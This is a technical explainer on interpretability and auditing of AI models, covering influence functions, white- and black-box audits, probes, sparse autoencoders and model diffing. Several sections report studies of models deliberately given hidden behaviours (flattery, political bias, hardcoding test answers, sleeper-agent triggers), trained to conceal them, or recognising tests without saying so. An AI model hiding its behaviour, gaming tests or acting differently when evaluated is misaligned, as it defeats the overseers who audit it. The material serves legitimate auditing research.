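$$\Delta f(x) \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(x)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z).$$

$L(z)$ is the loss, a measure of the model's error on the removed example, and all gradients are with respect to the weights. The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ describes how strongly, and in which direction, the example was affecting the weights. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average training loss. Its inverse converts $\nabla L(z)$ into a shift of the weights, which is small in directions where moving the weights would sharply increase that average loss. The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ converts the shift into a change in the output.

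For example, a model with a single weight might predict the same loss for every defaulted loan. Training it on losses of 1, 2, 3 and 10 thousand sets this prediction to their average, 4 thousand. If the training loss is half the squared error, then $H = 1$ and, in thousands, the gradient for the largest loan is $4 - 10 = -6$. The formula estimates that removing this loan would change the prediction by $-6/4 = -1.5$, to 2.5, but retraining on the other three gives 2. The estimate is poor because one loan is a quarter of the data. With 1,000 loans, the formula would understate the change by only 0.1%.

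$H$ takes the most computation and memory because it has one entry for every pair of weights. It has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights and about $5 \times 10^{21}$ for a language model with 70 billion, which makes it far too large to store or invert. The developer also needs a gradient for each training example, with one entry per weight. Barez and colleagues cover approximations of $H$ that need further shortcuts to save computation and memory, as well as TracIn, which estimates influence from how training progressed.

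These estimates are also less certain for large networks because the formula assumes that training settled at a minimum of the loss, which often isn't true. And if the model learned the same pattern from thousands of similar records, removing any one of them has almost no effect, so each may look unimportant. For language models, searching the training text for passages that match the output, as the tool OLMoTrace does, takes much less computation. A match shows that the text was in the training data, but not that it affected the answer.

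### The case for white-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need white-box access partly because it produces better attacks, meaning inputs designed to make a model fail. A program can use the model's gradients to calculate which small change to an image is most likely to cause an error. Many black-box attacks only approximate this, either by estimating the gradient from many queries or by developing the attack on an open model and then trying it on the closed one. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed on open models.

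The advantage is smaller for language models because text consists of separate tokens, so a program cannot change a word slightly in the direction of the gradient. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that black-box attacks on these models are competitive, and that people write some of the best ones. But the two approaches find different faults. Black-box searches often produce natural sentences, while gradient-guided searches find apparent gibberish that a human tester would be very unlikely to try. An auditor can also alter the activations directly. If the model still behaves well under such changes, that is stronger evidence of safety than a search over prompts that finds no failures.

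They also give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model adjusts its answers to the user's politics. If she can only query the model, the most she can do to rule this out is collect conversations in which it doesn't happen. With access to activations, she could train a classifier to detect whether the user has claimed to be liberal or conservative. If no classifier can detect this, the model has no information it could use to adjust its answers. This would be strong evidence against her suspicion, but one failed classifier is not enough, because it may have been too weak to find the information.

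Auditors can also fine-tune a model to test whether harmful abilities can be restored. Developers train models to withhold these abilities, but Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost completely undid this training. An auditor who only sends prompts may miss abilities that a user could restore this way. Inspecting training data can also reveal problems directly, as when researchers found child sexual abuse material in widely used datasets.

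Developers worry that such audits would leak their models. Casper and colleagues propose interfaces that let auditors run white-box tools remotely without copying the weights. These interfaces need careful design because some outputs that seem harmless, such as certain products of weights and activations, could let someone reconstruct the model. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock version of the model, or work at the developer's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities.

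*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have, and stresses that black-box results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. Black-box testing shares the limits of any query-based test, but it has an advantage over studying the weights. The bank's lending service may include rules or filters outside the neural network, and submitting an application tests these together with the network.

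### AuditBench

The case for white-box access rests mainly on what auditors could do with it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured what an automated auditor achieved with different tools. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 language models based on Llama 3.3 70B. For instance, one model flatters the user, and another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions.

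Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, by training models on conversations that demonstrated it or on invented documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to disclose it. One used discreet answers as examples, and the other, KTO, also used revealing answers as examples to avoid. The 14 behaviours and four combinations of training give 56 models. The researchers report that document-trained models disclosed their behaviour in response to about 51% of test prompts without training against disclosure, compared with about 2% after KTO.

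The auditor was an agent, a language model (Claude Haiku 4.5) that could use tools over many steps. In every configuration, it could chat with the model under investigation and set that model's system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. Twelve of the 13 configurations added one more tool or set of tools. The agent then submitted up to ten guesses, and succeeded if another language model judged that at least one described the planted behaviour. The agent investigated each model 16 times in each configuration, for a total of 896 runs per configuration.

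With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Three tools changed how it could prompt the model. Prefilling let the agent write the first words of the model's reply, user sampling made the model write the user's next message, and text completion removed the chat format. None raised the success rate on its own. But when an auxiliary language model wrote many varied inputs for a tool and returned all the results, success rose to 58.0% for text completion, 53.2% for user sampling and 51.6% for prefilling.

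The white-box tools did worse than this. They included sparse autoencoders, steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. Without KTO, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models but made little difference on conversation-trained models. After KTO, they lowered it by between three and four percentage points. Steering the model towards honesty reduced success to 22.3% overall, because the steered model often reported faults it did not have and the agent investigated those instead.

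Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce the right evidence without helping the agent, which they call a tool-to-agent gap. In about two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. On a model that cheats at programming problems by hardcoding the expected test answers, a sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the agent then asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. The success rates therefore measure the tool and the agent together, and the tools might rank differently with a better agent or an expert human.

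The set-up favoured black-box tools in another way. Sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and a related tool called the logit lens analysed activations from 50 generic prompts. Such prompts are unlikely to trigger one of the planted behaviours, giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and none of the white-box tools helped with it. With the scaffolded version of user sampling, the model produced messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on models without KTO.

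The best black-box tools, text completion and prefilling, also require a service that accepts raw text or lets the auditor write part of the reply, which many commercial services don't allow. Without that access, the 35.5% for chat alone is a better guide to what she can expect. The 13 configurations did not include gradient-guided attacks, fine-tuning or a search of the training data, so the results do not test several of the strongest arguments for white-box audits.

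### Earlier and later auditing tools

*Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Anthropic, 2025) found a larger role for white-box tools. Its agent investigated a single model with a hidden goal, using chat, interpretability tools and a search of the training data. Under realistic conditions, the agent found the goal in 13% of runs. Its main weakness was fixating on early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic describes the interpretability tools and the data search as key to success.

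This is compatible with AuditBench. The model in the 2025 experiment had learned its goal partly from documents, and in AuditBench white-box tools helped most on document-trained models. The 2025 agent could also search the training data, which AuditBench's agents could not. A single model is weak evidence about auditing in general, particularly as Anthropic used the same model to develop the agent. The increase from 13% to 42% came from organizing the search better, with no additional access. In AuditBench, too, the largest gains came from automating the work around a tool.

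Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a method that turns activations into text. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, reports that the method won an auditing game in only 12–15% of attempts, though this was four to five times as often as the baselines.

Another approach trains a small set of extra weights, called an introspection adapter, that makes a model describe what it has learned. The researchers create many models with known behaviours, then train one adapter to make each model report its own. Anthropic reports that these adapters also succeed on models whose behaviours and fine-tuning were very different from those used in the adapters' training. This approach needs access to weights, but the investigator can ask the model a question and read the answer, which might reduce the tool-to-agent gap.

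### Comparing a model with its earlier version

The white-box tools in AuditBench examined each finished model on its own. Model diffing instead compares a fine-tuned model with the one it came from, so the investigator can ignore what the two models share.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) did this using only the models' output scores. Both models process the same ordinary web text. At each position, a program subtracts the original model's score for every possible next token from the fine-tuned model's score and keeps the 100 tokens whose scores rose most. It then finds the tokens that appear most often on these lists. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking, for example, may give "cake" a higher score even in texts about other subjects. Kocher, West and colleagues recommend using 1,000 texts and the first 30 positions in each.

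The researchers tried the method on a copy of the model with the hidden goal. The model's developers had trained it on 52 false claims about what AI reward models prefer, and then trained it to hide this. The resulting list contained tokens related to at least a third of the claims. For example, "chocolate" matched the claim that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate. In separate tests, the method did better than a method that compares activations, even when the fine-tuning data included twice as much unrelated text.

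A relevant token is only a clue to what the model learned. "Kotlin", the name of a programming language, came fifth on the list, but it doesn't show that the model learned a false claim about a particular kind of Kotlin code. Kocher and colleagues already had a list of claims to match the tokens to, but an auditor would have to work out the claim herself. The choice of text also matters, because a bias about colour words in Spanish emerged only with Spanish or multilingual text.

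*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* instead subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and keeps only the strongest pattern in the difference. On AuditBench, this method did substantially better than earlier methods on document-trained models but stayed near the baseline on conversation-trained ones. A second method, which amplifies differences between output scores, performed equally well. It also worked without the original model, by comparing against a version with a safety prompt.

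These results suggest that knowing what changed in a model can matter more than seeing inside it. But fine-tuning a model on one narrow behaviour leaves unusually clear traces. A fault that developed gradually during the training of a commercial model may leave fainter ones, and an auditor may have no clean earlier version of the model for comparison. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes its output-score method as black-box, but many services don't provide scores for every token, and access to these scores is grey-box under Casper and colleagues' definitions.

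Gradients helped in some comparisons. *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* describes a game in which one team trains two image classifiers that perform almost identically on harmless data, but one has a hidden harmful behaviour. Another team has to identify the compromised classifier. Methods based on adversarial attacks succeeded every time when the auditors had hints, while integrated gradients and model diffing gave mixed results. Few of these methods carried over to language models, where auditors again needed hints about the kind of input that would trigger the behaviour.

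### Detecting whether a model recognizes a test

White-box access seems most necessary when a model may behave differently during a test. Testers usually look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning, which can be misleading. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two versions of Claude by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, the newer version identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the older one, but it mentioned unprompted that it was being tested in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%.

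Donnelly and colleagues studied whether activations can be used to detect when a model recognizes that it is being tested. To label these cases, they trained a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it judged that it was being tested, and to avoid discussing tests in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from the activations that preceded it, using ten probes, 22 variants of the Jacobian Lens (a tool that translates activations into likely words), and activation oracles.

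They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen run with the symbol than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The median AUC across four datasets was 0.661 for the best probe, 0.717 for the best Jacobian Lens variant, and 0.632 for the best activation oracle. These figures somewhat overstate performance because they are the best results from many variants. The methods did fairly well on some datasets, reaching 0.821 in one case, but stayed close to guessing on another.

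This task was harder than the one in AuditBench because each method had to sort individual conversations without any follow-up. In AuditBench, a vague clue could be enough, since the agent could ask follow-up questions and make ten guesses about a behaviour that stayed the same in every run. The researchers also built the tools on the original model and then applied them to the retrained one, whose activations may represent tests differently.

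The symbol is also an imperfect label. It appeared mostly on exam-like questions, and rarely on harmful requests that the original model sometimes recognized as tests of its intentions. A probe that correctly detected this second kind of recognition would therefore score poorly. Still, the methods could not reliably detect even the model's dependence on fairly obvious cues.

The experiment did not compare these tools with a black-box detector, so it doesn't show that queries would have done better. It did compare changing the model's activations with changing its prompt. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the symbol normally appeared in 5.0% of answers. Adding a vector for "evaluation" to the activations raised this to 40.8%, while a sentence in the system prompt saying that this was an evaluation raised it to 94.3%.

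## Testing a stated hypothesis with labelled data

The developer of the loan scorer suspects that her network marks down self-employed applicants. The form has no field for self-employment, but the network could infer it from a job title or an irregular income. She can use a probe to test whether the activations carry this information, but she needs an intervention to test whether it affects the score.

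### The procedure

1. She states the concept, for example "earns more than half of her income from her own business".
2. She writes a labelling rule that two people would apply in the same way, even to awkward cases such as a company director on a salary.
3. She collects files of both kinds that otherwise differ as little as possible. She might pair each self-employed borrower with an employee of the same age, income and debt.
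4. She chooses a layer of the network and saves its activations for every file.
5. She fits a probe to predict the label from these activations.
6. She measures its accuracy on different data, such as files from another region or a later year.
7. She changes the activations along the direction the probe found and checks whether the score responds.

The matching in step 3 matters because a probe will use anything that separates the two groups. If the self-employed borrowers in her sample are older, a probe that detects age will look successful. Matched pairs should also stay together when she splits the data. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) pairs each question about whether one thing causes another with the reversed question and keeps both in the same part of the data, so the probe is never tested on a question after training on its reverse.

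A researcher can choose a layer by fitting a probe at each one and comparing the probes on data not used for the final test. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) narrowed the search with activation patching before fitting their probes. They found that activations at the end of a statement affected whether the model called it true.

### Two ways to fit a probe

Logistic regression gives each activation a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability,

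$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

where $h$ is the row of activations. A computer adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the probabilities fit the labels. The difference-in-means method simply subtracts the average activations of the negative examples from those of the positive ones, $w = \mu_+ - \mu_-$.

Suppose a layer has two activations, $(s + d,\ d)$, where $s$ is 1 for self-employed applicants, $d$ is 1 for applicants with a large debt, and large debts are equally common in both groups. The difference in means is $(1, 0)$, which is how the activations change when an applicant becomes self-employed. But a probe with these weights computes $s + d$, so it gives the same score to an employee with a large debt and a self-employed person without one. Logistic regression learns weights proportional to $(1, -1)$, which recover $s$ without error by subtracting $d$. These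 weights are better for predicting self-employment but worse for editing the activations, because a step along $(1, -1)$ also changes $d$.

Marks and Tegmark found that, on simple true and false statements, difference-in-means probes were about as accurate as other probes, but their directions had more effect on the model's output. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) also found that these directions had a larger effect on behaviour, and suggests that this may explain why difference-in-means probes hold up better when the data change.

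### Where labels come from and how they fail

People can take labels from existing records or assign them by reading examples. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) warns that building a dataset for a single concept may take substantial human effort.

With language models, contrasting prompts can partly replace labelled examples. Barez and colleagues describe a probe for "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. The probe learned from pairs of prompts, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered once with yes and once with no. These pairs contained neither the trigger nor the misbehaviour, but the probe still separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUC above 0.99. The task may have been unusually easy, because the trigger changed the activations so much that many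 directions would have separated the two kinds of input.

Another model can also provide labels. Marks and Tegmark built a dataset of text ending in either the most likely or the hundredth most likely next token, according to a language model. Such labels are easy to produce, but they contain the model's errors.

The number of labels needed depends on the concept and the size of the layer. Thirty images have sometimes been enough for a visual concept. However, a linear probe on 4,096 activations can usually separate 1,000 training files perfectly even if their labels are random, so its accuracy on those files isn't evidence that the layer represents the concept. The test set also has to be large enough to estimate accuracy precisely. An accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points with 100 test files and two with 1,000.

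If 10% of the test labels are wrong at random, a perfect probe will score only about 90%. Random errors in the training labels do less damage than one might expect. If the two groups are the same size and 10% of the labels in each are flipped, each group's average moves a tenth of the way towards the other's. The difference in means then shrinks to 80% of its original length but, on average, keeps its direction.

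Systematic errors are worse. If the bank's records list builders as self-employed but miss consultants, the probe may learn to detect builders, and test labels from the same records won't reveal the mistake.

Correctly labelled data can still mislead if the labels correlate with another property of the text. In statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave the text. A probe trained on these statements could therefore learn to detect probable text instead of truth. In versions with "not", the correlation was −0.63, because the model gives "France" a high probability even after "The city of Paris is not in". Earlier truth probes had failed on statements containing "not". Training on both versions makes text probability much less useful for predicting the labels.

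### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which uses a probe to measure how a concept affects a class of predictions. To find out whether stripes matter when a network recognizes zebras, a user collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures, and fits a linear classifier to their activations. The concept activation vector $v$ points at right angles to the classifier's boundary, towards the striped examples. For each zebra picture $x$, the program then calculates

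$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v,$$

where $f(x)$ is the row of activations and $h$ computes the zebra score from it. $S(x)$ is positive if a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which this happens.

Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues refit the classifier, typically 500 times, against a different random set each time. They keep the concept only if a t-test shows that the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, the value they expect from a meaningless concept. At one layer, this test filtered out "dotted" for zebra pictures despite its high score.

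A concept can pass the test even if its pictures share a confound. The random pictures change from run to run, but the striped ones stay the same, so if the striped pictures all show clothing, the vector may partly represent clothing every time. With 500 runs, the test also detects very small deviations from 0.5, so an average score of 0.53 passes easily if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. The score counts only the signs of the effects, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every picture scores 1.

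Kim and colleagues checked TCAV on networks trained on pictures whose captions were sometimes wrong. They tested each network on pictures without captions to see how much it relied on the image, and the TCAV scores closely matched the results. By contrast, 50 people who looked at saliency maps, which highlight important pixels, correctly judged whether the image or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

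TCAV was also applied to a network that grades diabetic eye disease. For the mild grade, the TCAV score was high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with the moderate grade. This may explain why the network often graded mild cases as moderate.

### Presence and use

An ordinary probe doesn't measure sensitivity. For example, suppose a model receives two numbers, stores them as activations $h = (x_1, x_2)$, and outputs $h_1$. A probe with weights $(0, 1)$ reads $x_2$ perfectly, but setting $h_2$ to 0 never changes the output, which is $x_1$.

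Real networks can also carry information that later layers don't use, such as leftovers from earlier processing. The developer's probe could therefore detect self-employment with 99% accuracy even if the scorer treats self-employed applicants exactly like everyone else. Similarly, *Causal Tongue-Tie* reports that probes can read the direction of cause and effect from language models whose yes-or-no answers don't express it.

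### Control tasks with random labels

A powerful probe might learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using probes that predict a word's part of speech. Their control task randomly assigns each distinct word one of 45 labels, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can do well on this task only by memorizing which word has which label.

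A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A small neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between these accuracies selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. The network was 0.1 points more accurate on the real task, but its success is much weaker evidence about the activations. Cutting the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered control accuracy to 80.6% and left real accuracy almost unchanged.

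Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The first layer of the language model gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4 points).

These controls are disputed. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" must have the same random label as a noun and as a verb, so the control rewards pure memorization and bears little resemblance to language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own probe learned random labels with 74.48% accuracy, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations cannot help with random labels. Selectivity is therefore more useful for comparing similar probes than for deciding whether a single probe is acceptable.

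A control should test for the specific shortcut that the investigator is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will make a patch succeed. Activations from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The paper tests for this by shuffling the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat that control, with an average AUC advantage of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. The loan developer could similarly give each occupation a random label to see how much her probe gains from memorizing occupations.

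### Erasing the concept

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test use by removing a property from the activations and measuring how the model's performance changes. For a probe with a single direction $w$, the removal is

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

A property may be readable from several directions, so after removing one, the program fits another probe to what remains and removes that probe's direction too. It repeats this until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

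One study used the method to remove directions from the activations in the last layer of BERT, an early language model, and measured how accurately BERT then predicted words. For comparison, the study also removed the same number of random directions, because any large change to the activations can make predictions worse.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After erasing the property | After removing random directions |
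|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The probe detects phrase starts well, but erasing that information doesn't hurt word prediction. Erasing information about the 12 parts of speech does far more harm than random removal. Erasing grammatical relations cuts word-prediction accuracy to 7.1%, but this is weaker evidence than it appears, because removing 738 random directions had almost the same effect.

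The results also depend on the task and the layer. In this test, the model could see the words it had to predict. When the researchers hid those words, erasing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while random removal lowered it to 57.5%. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

Erasure can also make an unused property look important. Suppose the activations are $(x_1,\ x_1 + x_2)$ and the output is still the first activation, $x_1$. The probe direction for $x_2$ is $(-1, 1)$. Removing it turns both activations into $x_1 + x_2/2$, so the output changes even though the original model didn't use $x_2$. An intervention therefore has to remove every trace of the concept (completeness) and leave everything else unchanged (selectivity). *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes judging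 interventions by both standards.

An unchanged output is not conclusive either, as Barez and colleagues point out, because of the same redundancy that can mislead activation patching.

### Steering along the probe's direction

The developer can also add a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations instead of removing the concept. If pushing the activations towards "self-employed" consistently raises the predicted risk, the direction influences the score. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) argues that if pushing them towards the correct label improves the model's performance, this is evidence that the model had misrepresented the property.

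Steering also needs a control, because a strong push disturbs the output in many ways. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compares how much a push along a truth direction changes the probability of correct tokens and of random tokens. Even a much larger effect on correct tokens does not explain how the model normally computes its answer, because the push may act through a mechanism that the model doesn't otherwise use.

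The result of steering also depends on how the investigator fitted the probe. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, predicted the birth years of 8,000 people from the activations of Llama-2-7B. They replaced one person's activation along the probe's direction with another person's and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth moved accordingly. An ordinary least-squares probe had the lowest reading error (0.067), but swapping along its direction left the squared error in the decade at 13.7, the same as without a swap. A ridge probe, which adds a penalty for large weights, had a higher reading error (0.251) but reduced the decade error to 7.1. A direction trained directly to make the swap work reduced it to 6.4.

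If the activations vary independently along a set of directions, the ridge weight on each one is

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where $\mathrm{cov}$ is the covariance with birth year, $\sigma^2$ is the variance along that direction, $n$ is the number of people and $\lambda$ sets the penalty. Without a penalty, $\lambda$ is 0, and a direction with almost no variance can get a huge weight from a chance correlation. The penalty prevents this. As $\lambda$ grows, the weights become proportional to the covariances, which for a yes-or-no label gives the difference in means.

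The comparison makes the ordinary probe's readings look somewhat more accurate than they are, because the researchers measured the reading error on the same people they used to fit the probe. The swap test is biased against directions with little variance, since two people's activations hardly differ along them. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by its effect in interventions, not by reading accuracy alone.

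### Separating what a probe reads from what drives behaviour

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) asked which parts of a working probe affect the model. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and trained a probe that separated true from false statements in the model's activations with an AUC of 0.98. They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features once by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, and once by how strongly the model's answer responded to a small change in the feature.

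The two rankings had little in common. Their top 100 features overlapped by 12, although chance would give fewer than one. The researchers then removed sets of features and counted how often the answer flipped between true and false. In a comparison with 16 features per set, they found:

| What they removed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features chosen by alignment and activation strength | 17.6% |
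| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 features with the largest gradients | 5.4% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

Larger sets of features that were high in both rankings flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random features. The most aligned features strongly affected the probe's output but had little effect on the answers.

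Removing the probe's whole direction had a clear effect, although the title could suggest that the probe found something irrelevant. It would be a mistake to infer from the probe's weights that the features closest to its direction drive the model. Accounting for how strongly each feature was active identified influential features much better, without using the gradient ranking.

Removing features didn't make the model honest. In one test, 86 of the 90 answers that flipped went from "true" to "false", regardless of which was correct. The main results come from one model and one layer. When Tiwari and colleagues tried a probe for cheating in code, the autoencoder preserved only 26% of the probe's signal, too little for the same analysis.

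A check of logistic probes gives another reason not to read meaning into weights. Changing the strength of the penalty left training accuracy between 98% and 100%, but it could almost completely change which 30 features had the largest weights.

### When a probe is worth its labels

Once the developer has labels, she can train a linear probe and run it on every application, since probing a layer of 4,096 activations takes only 4,096 multiplications. She can also use it to answer a precise question and measure its error rate, including how many employees it wrongly flags as self-employed.

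If she only wants to know which applicants are self-employed, a probe that detects this reliably is enough. Barez and colleagues say the same about safety filters, and they also consider probes suitable for checking whether a model encodes sensitive information. To claim that the scorer penalizes self-employment, she also needs an intervention that tests whether the scorer uses that information. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because the information may be in another layer.

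The measured error rate applies only to data like the test data. A probe trained on data about builders and shopkeepers may miss delivery riders when the bank starts lending to them. Sharkey and colleagues see a considerable risk of spurious correlations because activations have so many dimensions, and they recommend out-of-distribution tests that vary the features relevant to the task. The developer could test separate occupations, income levels and regions, but each new test set needs its own labels.

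More labels cannot make up for a missing hypothesis. A perfect probe for self-employment does not show whether the scorer also relies on postcode. In the pneumonia case, a probe could have tested whether the network encoded asthma, but only after someone had thought of asthma and labelled the patients who had it.

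## Bottom-up analysis: searching without a hypothesis

A bottom-up search of the pneumonia network can find the asthma fault without anyone suspecting it first. The investigator splits the network's activations into recurring components, looks at the patients for whom each component is active, and then works out what the component represents. If one component is active for patients with asthma and is associated with a low predicted risk, she has found the fault. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), and most of the evidence on bottom-up analysis comes from studies of SAEs on language models.

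### Training a sparse autoencoder

A single activation is usually hard to interpret because it responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more concepts than it has activations. Each concept has its own direction, which is a pattern across the whole row of activations. The directions overlap, but this causes little confusion as long as only a few concepts occur in any one input.

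An SAE is a small extra network that tries to recover these directions. Its encoder turns a row of activations $h$ into a much longer row $z$, and its decoder rebuilds the original row from $z$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the directions that make up the dictionary, and each entry of $z$ is the strength of one dictionary feature. These features are patterns in the activations, unlike the input features that LIME and SHAP score.

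Training adjusts both sets of weights to minimize

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|,$$

averaged over many inputs. The squared difference is the reconstruction error. The sum is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most entries of $z$ to zero, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts.

For example, suppose a layer has two activations and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The row (3, 4) can be reconstructed exactly as either 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) or 5 × (0.6, 0.8). With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.7 for using two features and 0.5 for using one, so training favours the single feature.

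The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. The loss with the single feature is $(5 - z)^2 + 0.1z$, which is lowest at $z = 4.95$ instead of 5. A TopK SAE avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ strongest features for each input. In SAEs that use the penalty, researchers usually fix the length of every direction at 1. Otherwise training could halve the strengths and double the lengths of the directions, which lowers the penalty without making anything sparser.

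Bottom-up analysis needs no labels, but it takes data and computing time. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 73,728 features on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. Each SAE needed 500 million tokens of ordinary web text and about 12 hours on one A100 processor.

### Naming the features

A trained SAE returns numbered features without names. To name a feature, an investigator examines the inputs that activate it most and looks for what they have in common. When there are tens of thousands of features, researchers use a language model to do this.

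Korznikov and colleagues used a common procedure to score the interpretability of 200 randomly chosen features. For each feature, GPT-4o-mini received up to 15 passages that activated the feature strongly and wrote a short description. A separate copy of the model then received the description and 100 new passages, half of which activated the feature, and predicted which ones did. The feature's interpretability score is the accuracy of these predictions, and guessing would score 50%.

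The analysis therefore needs labels at this stage instead of at the start. Checking 200 features takes 20,000 judgements about whether a passage fits a description, and checking a dictionary of 16,000 would take 1.6 million. A language model can make these judgements cheaply, but it gets some of them wrong.

The score shows how well a description predicts the feature, which may not be enough for the investigator's purpose. Suppose the developer of the loan scorer trains an SAE on past applications and finds a feature whose top files all show irregular income. She might call it "self-employed", but "seasonal worker" could fit equally well. As with a probe, she needs labelled files to decide between these names and an intervention to learn whether the feature affects the loan score. But she needs labels only for the few features she wants to pursue.

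An average score over randomly chosen features can also overstate how interpretable the features are. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025 that some features are active on a large share of inputs and hard to interpret. These count no more in the average than features that are almost never active, so the researchers tried weighting each score by how often the feature is active.

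### Missing, split and unstable features

A feature with a sensible name can still fail to activate when the concept is present. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words starting with S that does not activate on "short", because a more specific feature for "short" has taken over part of its direction. They call this absorption. The sparsity penalty causes it, because the penalty is lower for one specific feature than for a general and a specific one together. A larger dictionary may also split one feature into several. Splitting "bank" into "investment bank" and "river bank" is helpful, but some splits produce features that only detect particular words.

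The dictionary also depends on the random seed used in training. Retraining on the same data with a different seed often reproduces fewer than half of the features, according to Barez and colleagues. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to reappear, while rare ones vary. If the developer's "irregular income" feature disappears when she retrains the SAE, she should be cautious about treating it as part of how the scorer works.

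Rewording the input can also stop a feature from activating. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased texts and recorded whether the features of a TopK SAE on GPT-2 stayed active. Rare features stayed active in 64.5% of cases when the SAE allowed 32 features per input, but in only 49.7% when it allowed 128, although reconstruction improved. Common features stayed active in over 95% of cases, even in the largest dictionary.

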